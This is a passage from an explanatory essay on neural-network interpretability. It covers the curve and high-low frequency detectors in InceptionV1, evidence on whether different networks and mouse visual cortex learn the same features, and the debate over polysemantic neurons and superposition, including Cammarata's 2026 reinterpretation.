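### Writing the circuit by hand

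Someone who understands an algorithm should be able to write it again. Olah tried this with the curve detectors in a clean-room reimplementation, which is written without copying the original. In his 2020 talk, he described the result as a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without any training. The program sets the weights of the edge detectors first, then those of the lines and early curves, and finally those of the curve detectors.

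Cammarata extended the program for *Curve Circuits*, an article published with Goh and colleagues in January 2021. They tested the handmade neurons on drawn curves and found that these neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. But the handmade neurons lacked the natural ones' tolerance for different colours and textures, so they reproduced the main idea, though not everything that makes the natural neurons work on photographs.

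This is probably the best of the seven arguments, because a program based on a wrong explanation usually won't work, whereas a visualization can look convincing even if its explanation is wrong. The program's success shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect drawn curves, but doesn't rule out that the network has other ways of detecting them. The handmade version would probably not meet Goh's standard for a faithful translation, since a network that used it would struggle with colour and texture.

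### Dogs facing left and right

Curve detectors are in an early layer, so *Zoom In* also describes a circuit that spans four layers and recognizes dogs' heads. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 uses many neurons to recognize them. In three of the circuit's layers, some neurons detect parts of left-facing heads, matching neurons detect parts of right-facing heads, and the two groups inhibit each other. Neurons at the end of the circuit respond to a head facing either way.

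Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". If *l* and *r* are the evidence for a head facing left and right, a simplified version is

output = max(0, l − r) + max(0, r − l).

With l = 1 and r = 0.2, the output is 0.8, and swapping the two values gives the same result. But if both are 1, as they might be for a jumble of eyes, snouts and fur, the output is 0. The real circuit is less strict, because some parts of a head also excite the final neurons directly. The positions of the weights also make sense. In neurons that detect a head with a neck, for example, the head excites the neuron only when it is on the correct side.

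The researchers were surprised that training had produced this. The network could have responded to any mixture of the parts, regardless of their arrangement, which is how many people thought classifiers worked.

If the explanation is right, editing the circuit should have a predictable effect. Olah reported that the network misclassified animals facing right after the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks. This is better evidence than a plausible diagram, because removing an unimportant neuron would have changed little, and removing a general animal detector would have affected animals facing both ways.

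Deeper layers are harder to study this way because more of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bozoukov says that this limited the early work on circuits there, and used sparse autoencoders instead. In mixed4b, this newer method also found separate features for animals facing left and animals facing right. They occurred mainly in the branch with 5×5 filters and were connected to features in the same branch of other layers, although this circuit is only one example.

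### Months of work

The team expected to study the curve family for a week, but it took months. At three months for every ten neurons, studying all 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 would take 250 years. The team argued that most neurons don't need this much attention. They had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and thought visualizations and dataset examples usually made a family's main function clear within seconds.

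But the dispute was about whether such first impressions were reliable. The months of work showed that one was mostly right, for a family of neurons the team had chosen because it was easy to test. Finding out how often first impressions are right would require studying a random sample of neurons with the same care.

Other researchers tried to automate part of the work. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) starts with one feature and estimates how important each grid of weights is to it. It removes the less important grids, leaving a much smaller network that still computes the feature. This can automatically produce circuit diagrams like Cammarata's, but a person still has to work out what the remaining neurons detect and why the connections make sense.

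### The missing curve detectors

Four years after the team noticed gaps between the ten neurons, Liv Gorton filled several of them in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early-vision layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training picture. Each feature an autoencoder learns is a direction in activation space, so it can combine several neurons. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier research had found most of the curve detectors.

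Gorton then tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves the Clarity team had used. Some closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. The network had apparently stored these curves in combinations of neurons, so they couldn't be found by studying one neuron at a time.

Gorton also examined a double curve neuron. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features: one for each curve, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties for using many features at once. The feature for both curves became weaker and the two single-curve features stronger, which fits the idea that the neuron represented two separate features.

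These results support the first claim in *Zoom In* as written, since the claim defined features as directions and allowed for combinations of neurons. They also show that the list of known curve detectors was incomplete, even in the layer people had studied most closely. The study, which Gorton calls "a very early report," relies on selected examples, so it doesn't show how many features in these layers are as easy to interpret.

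Gorton also found that a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one of its normalization steps, which rescale activations. The difference significantly changed the network's behaviour, so anyone who had tried to replicate the early results with this copy would have been studying a somewhat different network. Gorton corrected the copy before running the experiments.

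A later method finds families of features without anyone having to sort them by hand. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, made 32 versions of each picture, consisting of 16 rotations and their mirror images. The method learns features that predict the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original picture. Each feature therefore comes with 32 blocks of numbers, and shifting the blocks around imitates a rotation or reflection. Two features *i* and *j* belong together if one closely matches some transformed version of the other:

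S_ij = max_g cos(f_i, g(f_j)).

In mixed3b, the features formed groups that largely matched the families the Clarity team had identified by eye. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched after 180 degrees. The groups were less distinct when Gorton used an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The match with the Clarity team's families makes it less likely that the team had imposed them on the neurons, although the new method builds in rotations and reflections, so it was almost certain to find that kind of symmetry.

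### One curve feature instead of ten

An autoencoder that learns more features than a layer has neurons could divide the full circle of orientations as finely as its settings allow. The extra curve detectors might then reflect how the method divides the activations, rather than separate things the network stores. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue for this interpretation in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Most of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author.

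As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the activations it produces in mixed3b trace a closed loop. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes activations with separate directions, so it needs many of them to cover the loop. Fel and colleagues instead learned features in blocks of 16 directions. Each block turns on or off as a whole, and when it is on, it can represent any point in the space its directions span. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation and reproduced the whole loop.

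They then described the position on the loop, m(θ), as a sum of waves in the orientation θ. The first three waves repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees and account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% together. The second wave is the same for a curve and for that curve upside down, and Fel and colleagues suggest that neuron families whose responses repeat every 180 degrees respond to this part of the signal.

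The extra waves make it possible to detect a narrower range of orientations. Suppose each wave traces a circle and the circles lie in perpendicular planes. A direction that points at orientation φ on the loop then gives a response proportional to

0.59 cos(θ − φ) + 0.18 cos 2(θ − φ) + 0.12 cos 3(θ − φ).

For a curve 45 degrees away from φ, the response is about 37% of the maximum, compared with 71% if there were only the first wave. A curve neuron can therefore respond to a fairly narrow range of orientations even though it reads from the same loop as all the others.

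Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragments of one continuous feature. If so, *Zoom In* was right that the network represents curves in an orderly way, but wrong to treat a single direction as the natural unit. Auditing a network by listing its features would also be more complicated, since the same part of mixed3b could add one entry to the list, or ten, or more, depending on the method.

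The ten neurons are still not an arbitrary division of the loop, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and the next layer's weights connect to individual neurons. The block is a more compact description of what the layer represents about curves, while the early circuit diagrams show how the weights compute it. Researchers could test whether later layers use the loop as one feature by moving an activation along it and checking whether the circle and spiral detectors respond as they would to a rotated curve.

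## Do different networks learn the same features?

All the curve detectors described so far belong to one classifier from 2014. Studying them helps researchers understand later models only if other networks learn similar things. *Zoom In* made this its third claim, called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If a strong version is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it to look up much of what a new network contains. If the claim is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research could survive that, but compared the work to studying cells in a world where every species had completely different organelles.

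*Zoom In* described its own evidence as "anecdotal". Its main examples were curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which appeared in four classifiers with quite different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). The team had also seen a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of ImageNet. In their guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1, they wrote that they were "quite surprised" to see the same neuron families recur in other networks beyond the first layer. But all these features were in early layers, and *Zoom In* left open whether features that recur across networks were the exception or the rule.

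### Detectors for a change in texture

Curve detectors were easy to expect because neuroscientists had already found them in animals, but Schubert and colleagues (2021) did not expect the high-low frequency detectors they found while going through InceptionV1's early layers. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes 15 of these neurons in mixed3a. Each responds to a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. Frequency here means how rapidly brightness changes across a picture, so sharp fur has a high frequency and a blurred lawn has a low one.

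The detectors help find the edges of objects because a camera usually focuses on its subject and blurs the background. One of them responds strongly to a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background. It also responds where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, so it detects the change in texture rather than the object's edge. When the team drew patterns with a different frequency on each side and rotated them, each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of directions, and together the neurons covered all directions.

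A network could build such a detector from earlier neurons that already respond to a contrast in one direction. It could also use neurons that respond to fine or smooth texture in general, and let the positions of the weights supply the direction. InceptionV1 mostly does the second. The strongest inputs from conv2d2 form two clusters, one for fine textures and one for smooth, and all the detectors use the same two clusters. Schubert and colleagues confirmed this by factorizing the weights, which approximates them as

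w_j(c, d) ≈ h_c · H_j(d) + l_c · L_j(d).

Here w_j(c, d) is the weight from channel *c* at offset *d* to detector *j*. The numbers h_c and l_c, which can't be negative, give the channel's share in the fine and smooth clusters. H_j and L_j are maps of where each cluster excites or inhibits the detector, and they turned out to be almost exact opposites. A simplified detector for fine texture on the left is therefore

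activation = max(0, fine_left − fine_right + smooth_right − smooth_left).

Sharp feathers to the left of a blurred background give 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. A picture that is furry all over gives 0. The mirror image of the feathers gives −2, which ReLU changes to 0.

In the next layer, eight of the 20 neurons with the strongest weights from these detectors help detect boundaries, usually regardless of which side has the finer texture. The detectors also inhibit some neurons, since a change in texture suggests that a region may not belong to a single object.

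### What counts as the same feature

Before *Zoom In*, other researchers had found pairs of neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated. *Zoom In* argued that this didn't settle the question, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures show dogs and another 20 show other furry animals. If the fur neuron's activation is 1 for all 120 and the dog neuron's is 1 for the 100 dogs, and both are 0 otherwise, their correlation is 0.90. If the pictures included no other furry animals, the correlation would be 1, even though the neurons detect different things.

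To get stronger evidence, researchers would have to establish what the neurons detect in each network separately. They would then have to find matching features across several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects these features in each network.

Schubert and colleagues did part of this comparison for high-low frequency detectors. They found families of these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also factorized the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3. As in InceptionV1, they got one factor for fine texture and one for smooth, with opposite maps. InceptionV1 has a bottleneck before mixed3a that squeezes the weights into a similar form, so the original result might have been a product of its design. That is less likely because the pattern also appeared in networks without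 the bottleneck.

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* lists several ways in which circuits in two models can match: what they do, when they form during training, where they sit, and how they relate to other parts. High-low frequency detectors match in all of these ways except possibly timing, which Schubert and colleagues didn't examine. This makes them better evidence that different networks learn the same features than a correlation would be. However, the team chose the examples and compared the visualizations by eye, and they compared the weights for only one step of the circuit. They report only three candidate detectors in the AlexNet trained on scenes.

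### A similar response in mice

*Zoom In* suggested a harder test, looking in animals for features first discovered in artificial networks. Finding one would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something close to this. They showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise in the recordings, was 0.71.

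With this model they could do feature visualization on a mouse. For each neuron, they optimized one image to produce the highest predicted response, then made 20 more that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of that predicted response. This is the same idea as the 2017 diversity term. When they showed the images to the mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

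For many neurons, the varied images had two parts. One part could be any crop from a certain texture, while the other had to contain a fixed pattern. The mouse neurons responded 86% as strongly to images the researchers assembled from these two parts as to the varied images, and 31% as strongly to images made from texture alone. For about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part had a higher frequency than the fixed part.

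Ding and colleagues also took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and the background with different stripes. Of 1,200 modeled neurons, 99.1% preferred a picture with a boundary in it. For 39.2%, the two sides of the preferred picture differed only in the frequency of the stripes, and for 21.6%, only in their direction. Because they ran this test on the model and not on the mice, the evidence that real neurons prefer a change in frequency is less direct than the evidence for the two parts.

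The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors is close but not exact, since nobody has reported that InceptionV1's detectors need a fixed pattern on the smooth side. It's also unclear how much this counts as a successful prediction. Ding and colleagues were looking for whatever changes each neuron tolerates, and they draw the parallel in their discussion. One of them, Sophia Sanborn, had talked with the Clarity team about links to neuroscience before *Zoom In* came out. The abstract of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems", but the published abstract leaves this out, and the discussion says only that the feature "may be" common to both.

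The mouse study is still the most impressive support for universality, because a mouse's brain and an image classifier have little in common apart from the visual world. It supports a shared feature rather than a shared circuit. Ding and colleagues used a wiring map of mouse cortex to study how tolerance to changes builds up from neuron to neuron, but they didn't look for separate inputs for fine and smooth texture.

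### Counting the neurons that networks share

None of this says what proportion of a network's neurons have a counterpart elsewhere. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured it for language models under the most favourable conditions they could arrange. They compared five copies of GPT-2 with the same design and training data, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For each neuron *i* in one copy, they searched every other copy *m* for the neuron *j* with the most similar activations over 100 million tokens, and calculated

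excess_i = average over m of (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ′_ij).

Here ρ is the correlation between two neurons, and the baseline ρ′ is the correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer. If ρ exceeds ρ′, individual neurons match better than arbitrary directions do.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, about 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in the small version. The shared neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some respond to words that begin with a certain letter, one to a comma in the previous token, and another to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that removing the shared neurons significantly increased the error. These neurons appeared early in training, and more than 80% of them remained shared at later stages.

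Counting matching neurons may understate how much the networks have in common. Schubert and colleagues noticed that high-low frequency detectors in different networks respond most strongly to slightly different directions. If two networks both represent every orientation of a curve but divide the orientations among their neurons at different angles, the neurons will match imperfectly. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four language models trained from different random starts and reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure, although one part of that structure developed differently in two of the models.

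In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) ran the same pictures through an image generator and several other vision models. They kept a pair of neurons from different models only if each was among the other's five closest matches. Neurons that passed this test in every model included detectors for edges and faces. However, a mutual match can still be poor, because any two networks will have some neurons that are each other's closest match.

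Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, checked for this with untrained networks, which gave few matches and no trend with size. They also extended the method to language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. In both, the number of shared neurons grew roughly as

R = c · N^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7,

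where N is the number of neurons in the model. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by 60%.

Their explanation is that a network has more features than neurons and can give only the most useful ones a neuron of their own. Suppose the usefulness of the *r*-th feature falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. If the network divides a budget proportional to N so as to maximize Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), the best division is

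s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 for the rest.

The total budget is then roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). A β of about 1.7 gives the exponent of 0.6. The remaining features share neurons in ways that differ between networks, which makes those neurons hard to match.

This theory also predicts that shared neurons will respond more selectively as models grow, and the researchers found that they do. In one language model, a shared neuron scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages, while an unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. A periodic table of neurons would therefore have more selective entries for a larger model but cover a smaller part of that model. The smaller coverage is a problem for anyone hoping to audit a model by looking up its neurons.

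### The same algorithm with different parts

Two networks could also solve a problem by the same method but share few features. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested this in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), using tasks small enough for them to work out the whole algorithm. The networks had to combine two elements of a mathematical group, for example by naming the rearrangement of five objects that results from doing one rearrangement after another.

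The simplest case is clock arithmetic, where a network adds *a* and *b* on a clock with *n* hours. For each possible answer *c*, it computes a score of

2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which is highest when c is the correct answer. With 113 hours, this works for any whole number *k* from 1 to 112, so a network can choose among many frequencies. For other groups, matrices take the place of the waves, and the network has a similar choice between sets of matrices.

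Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups and found this algorithm every time. But which matrices a network used depended on its random starting point, even when the design and data were identical. In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks used two sets of matrices, usually the same two, but some used different sets or more than two. They concluded that the evidence supports "weak universality", meaning that networks share principles, and contradicts "strong universality", meaning that they learn the same features and circuits every time.

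These tasks may exaggerate the differences between networks, because they are mathematically guaranteed to have several correct solutions. There may be fewer good ways to find the edge of a bird in a photograph. Still, the experiment shows that someone who understands one network completely can be wrong about which features another uses.

### Between vision and language

The evidence for shared features comes from comparing vision models with other vision models, or language models with other language models. Dravid and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately. A high-low frequency detector has nothing to respond to in ordinary text, so we shouldn't expect a language model to contain one. Features for concepts such as eyes are more plausible candidates for sharing between the two kinds. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a study of language models in which one feature responded to eyes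 in a face drawn with typed characters, in drawing code, and in prose. This shows that one model recognized a concept in several kinds of text, but not that an image classifier has the same feature.

General patterns have somewhat more support. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) pointed to neurons in language models that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. He compared them to the families of curve detectors, with token and language in place of orientation. But most of his examples still came from vision, and he wrote that such structure had been much harder to find in language models because they spread their features over many neurons. Researchers have found some circuits of attention heads in many language models, but these can't be copies of anything in InceptionV1, which has no attention heads.

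The methods have carried over best from image classifiers to language models. In both, researchers can collect the inputs that activate a neuron, look for its counterpart in another model, read its weights, and remove it to see what changes. Dravid and colleagues also got the same range of exponents for both using the same matching procedure. Shared methods are a weaker kind of universality than the one *Zoom In* proposed, since both kinds of network consist of layers of weighted sums, and a method that relies only on that ought to work on either. Researchers who move from image classifiers to language models can bring their tools and some idea of what patterns to look for, but they have to identify the features from scratch.

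## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Circuits research works only if someone can describe in a few words what a neuron detects. That was possible for neurons that detect curves or changes in texture, but some neurons deeper in InceptionV1 seemed to have no single description. The best-known example is neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, or 4e:55. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* illustrated it with generated images of cats, foxes and cars, and suggested that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread both this neuron and the circuit they had used to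 explain why polysemantic neurons form.

### Twenty-five connections in one

A large positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is easy to interpret, because wheels are evidence for cars. The same weight from 4e:55 to a neuron that responds to trucks, sofas and kittens would be ambiguous, because it could mean that car fronts are evidence for trucks or that cat faces are evidence for kittens. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, a researcher has to consider 25 connections that can't be separated. A third such neuron in the chain raises the number of combinations to 125.

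Polysemantic neurons also make it harder to audit a network by listing what its neurons detect. An auditor who labels a neuron "cat" after looking at its strongest responses may never learn that it also responds to cars.

Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the neuron detected something cats and cars have in common. The generated images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The team hoped that researchers could eventually "unfold" a network into one whose features each had a single meaning, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

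### Neurons against random directions

Researchers had disagreed for years about whether individual neurons deserved special attention. They can study any weighted combination of a layer's neurons, called a direction, in the same way as a single neuron. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues chose directions at random and looked at the pictures that activated each one most. These pictures seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. If so, researchers had no reason to study neurons rather than other directions.

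David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Network Dissection* (2017), which replaced visual judgement with a measurement. They used pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to concepts such as lamps or grass. For each neuron, they marked the areas where it was most active and compared them with the areas for each concept:

overlap = area in both / area in either.

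If a neuron is active over 300 pixels, a lamp covers 500 and they share 200, the overlap is 200 of the 600 pixels covered by either, or one third. Network Dissection added up these areas over the whole collection of images, and counted a neuron as a detector if its overlap with the best-matching concept passed a threshold. It then rotated the layer's activations at random, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. Far fewer of the mixtures matched a concept, so the original neurons seemed to be special. One likely reason is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons.

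*Feature Visualization* reported experiences broadly consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. Some deliberate combinations of neurons also made sense. For instance, adding a neuron for black-and-white pictures to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic. But the article said its authors had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed.

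The 2013 and 2017 results may conflict less than they seem to. The pictures that most activate a random mixture of neurons probably often activate one or two of those neurons very strongly, so they can share a theme even if the mixture means nothing. People are also good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures. *Network Dissection* is the stronger evidence because it avoids that problem, though it can only detect concepts that someone has labelled.

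### A car feature among dog neurons

None of this explained why a network would produce a neuron like 4e:55. Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation based on one circuit. Layer mixed4c contains a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The researchers expected the next layer to have a similar but better car neuron. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors.

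The network had already separated cars from everything else and then apparently mixed them with other things again, so Olah and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons were "in some sense, deliberate". They called this superposition, which would let a network store more features than it has neurons if features that share neurons rarely occur together.

For superposition to be useful, something later in the network must separate the features again. Suppose the car neuron excites five dog neurons, while any one breed of dog excites only two of them. A later neuron could then detect cars with

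car = max(0, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ − 3).

A car gives 5 − 3 = 2, and a dog gives 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. An image with both a dog and a car would be harder to handle. *Zoom In* showed the first half of such a circuit, in which the car signal spreads across neurons, but did not show a later neuron that recombines it.

### Three features in two neurons

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of superposition, explains why a network might benefit from it. With one concept per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and recognizing dogs alone takes many concepts. But a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so features stored along them would interfere with each other only a little.

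Two neurons are enough to see how this works. Treat their activations as coordinates on a plane, and store cats, cars and lamps along three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), lamp = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network adds up the directions of the features in the picture. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of the two activations by that feature's matching coordinate, adds the products and applies ReLU.

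| In the picture | Activations | Readings before ReLU (cat, car, lamp) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat and a faint car (0.4) | 0.8, 0.35 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Cat, car and lamp | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the model recovers it perfectly because ReLU removes the negative interference. When two are present, it recovers each at half strength and can lose a faint one, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

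Whether this is worth doing depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. A network that gives cats and cars a neuron each, and always guesses the average for lamps, has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The three-way arrangement has an expected error of

3p²(1 − p) · ½ + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

Shared and separate neurons give the same error when the probability p that each feature is present is 1/3. If each feature is present half the time, separate neurons do better, with an error of 0.25 against 0.56 for sharing. If each is present 1% of the time, sharing gives an error about 65 times smaller.

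In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether training finds such arrangements by itself. Their small networks received a list of *n* features, x, squeezed it into fewer numbers, h, and tried to restore the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimized the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. The researchers varied sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero.

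In one experiment, the networks had to represent five features with only two numbers. When every feature was always present, a network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Superposition appeared once features were rare enough, without anyone designing it.

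The experiment showed that networks can do this, but the researchers had chosen the features in advance and deliberately included too many of them. Nobody knows the true list of features for InceptionV1. The toy networks' compressed values could also be negative, as the triangle requires, whereas a neuron can't output −0.5 after ReLU. The case that image classifiers used superposition therefore relied heavily on examples like the cars among the dogs.

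### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis. He had believed in superposition himself, and he and Olah found the car circuit together in 2019.

Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". The car signal spreads into the supposed dog neurons, but no later neuron combines them to recover it. He writes that the team published no other circuit of this kind, that he never saw another, and that as far as he knows nobody else has published one.

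The fullest summary of Cammarata's new explanation outside the essay is *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the Chinese technology news site Leiphone. On this account, the "dog" neurons detect whether something faces the camera and is symmetrical. Their visualizations showed dogs because ImageNet has far more pictures of dogs than of cars, and the optimization drifted towards dogs and got stuck there. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and remove connections, and found that the front-facing signal continues into the circuits for both cars and dogs.

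If this is right, a car seen from the side should activate the car neuron in mixed4c but hardly affect the "dog" neurons. If the network also represented cars in the "dog" neurons, the angle should matter much less. Later car neurons should also use a front-facing view as one cue among several, and should not need the exact pattern of all the "dog" neurons to detect a car.

Cammarata explains 4e:55 similarly. According to Leiphone, it detects a V shape. The pointed face of a fox, the front of a car, a flame and the V-shaped jets from a fireboat all excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. The team found this by generating images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and by studying what inhibits the neuron as well as what excites it. The optimizer had previously added whiskers and fur because they also raise the activation, and researchers mistook these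 details for what the neuron detects.

The flames and water jets are the best evidence here, since they are neither cats nor cars. The round shapes inhibit the neuron, which helps show what its weights calculate, even though ReLU turns every negative value into zero and later layers receive no information about the strength of the inhibition. A stricter test would use drawn shapes, as the Clarity team did with curves. A plain V, with no fur or headlights, should activate the neuron, and rounding its point should weaken the response. Without such a test, "V shape" is a loose description, because many photographs contain a V somewhere.

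Even if the description is correct, the neuron still responds to both cats and cars, and later layers have to distinguish them. But a researcher reading its weights would only have to follow one meaning instead of three.

### The muddled last layers

When the team first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made its later layers "overflow", and says weak visualization tools made the problem look worse. He retrained the network with ordinary, later improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easily interpretable, and he calls the result the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands.

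He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. Smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons made networks mix unrelated things in the same neuron, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to understand.

The result is striking, but superposition may be least useful in the last layer of a classifier. The original mixed5b has 1,024 neurons and the network sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, so there is about one neuron per category. Cammarata also judges for himself which neurons are easily interpretable. In the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, people predicted the responses of units in a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, no better than those of units in GoogLeNet. That experiment covered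 units from many layers and used older visualization methods, so its results don't directly contradict his. A similar experiment on the retrained networks would show whether other people find these neurons as clear as he does.

Leiphone describes a more extreme test on layer mixed3b, which signals can't bypass. Cammarata cut its 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, but they responded to broader features than the original neurons had. One responded to curves and rings in general, which had previously taken ten separate curve detectors.

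This test is less decisive than it seems, because superposition helps only when few features are present at once. Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases. If 480 features were each that common, about 53 would be active at a typical position, and ten neurons could not distinguish them. We would then expect a few broad features under either theory. A better test would narrow a layer whose features are rare.

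Gorton's sparse autoencoders provide some further evidence for shared neurons in InceptionV1. They split a neuron for double curves into separate features for each curve. But the two curves are closely related, so this neuron fits Cammarata's view better than a neuron that mixes cats and cars would.

### How a neuron might grow

Cammarata explains why so many neurons seem to have several meanings by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. He reports that one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 article by Goh, Cammarata and others, before Cammarata had watched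 neurons grow.

Leiphone gives a visual example in which a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

The theory and superposition predict different things about training. If the theory is right, a neuron's new responses should be related to something it already detects, whereas superposition would favour pairs of things that seldom occur together, whether or not they are related. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the hardest neurons to interpret that he could find. He says that they were growing into "reasonable, adjacent territory". But a determined person can connect almost any two things through enough steps. A sceptic could check his reading by mixing real training histories with fake ones assembled from different neurons, and asking people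 to tell them apart.

Recursive generalization could also explain why so few neurons match between networks. If a neuron's offshoots depend on accidents early in training, two networks could start with the same detector and end up with different offshoots. Dravid and colleagues explained the poor matching by assuming that networks have more features than neurons, which is the usual reason for expecting superposition.

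### The 90% estimate

The essay attracted attention mainly because Cammarata extended its argument to language models. He counts "neuron poles", treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of the poles do a single main job, though many of these also do minor, related ones. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same year, scored the neurons of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0.

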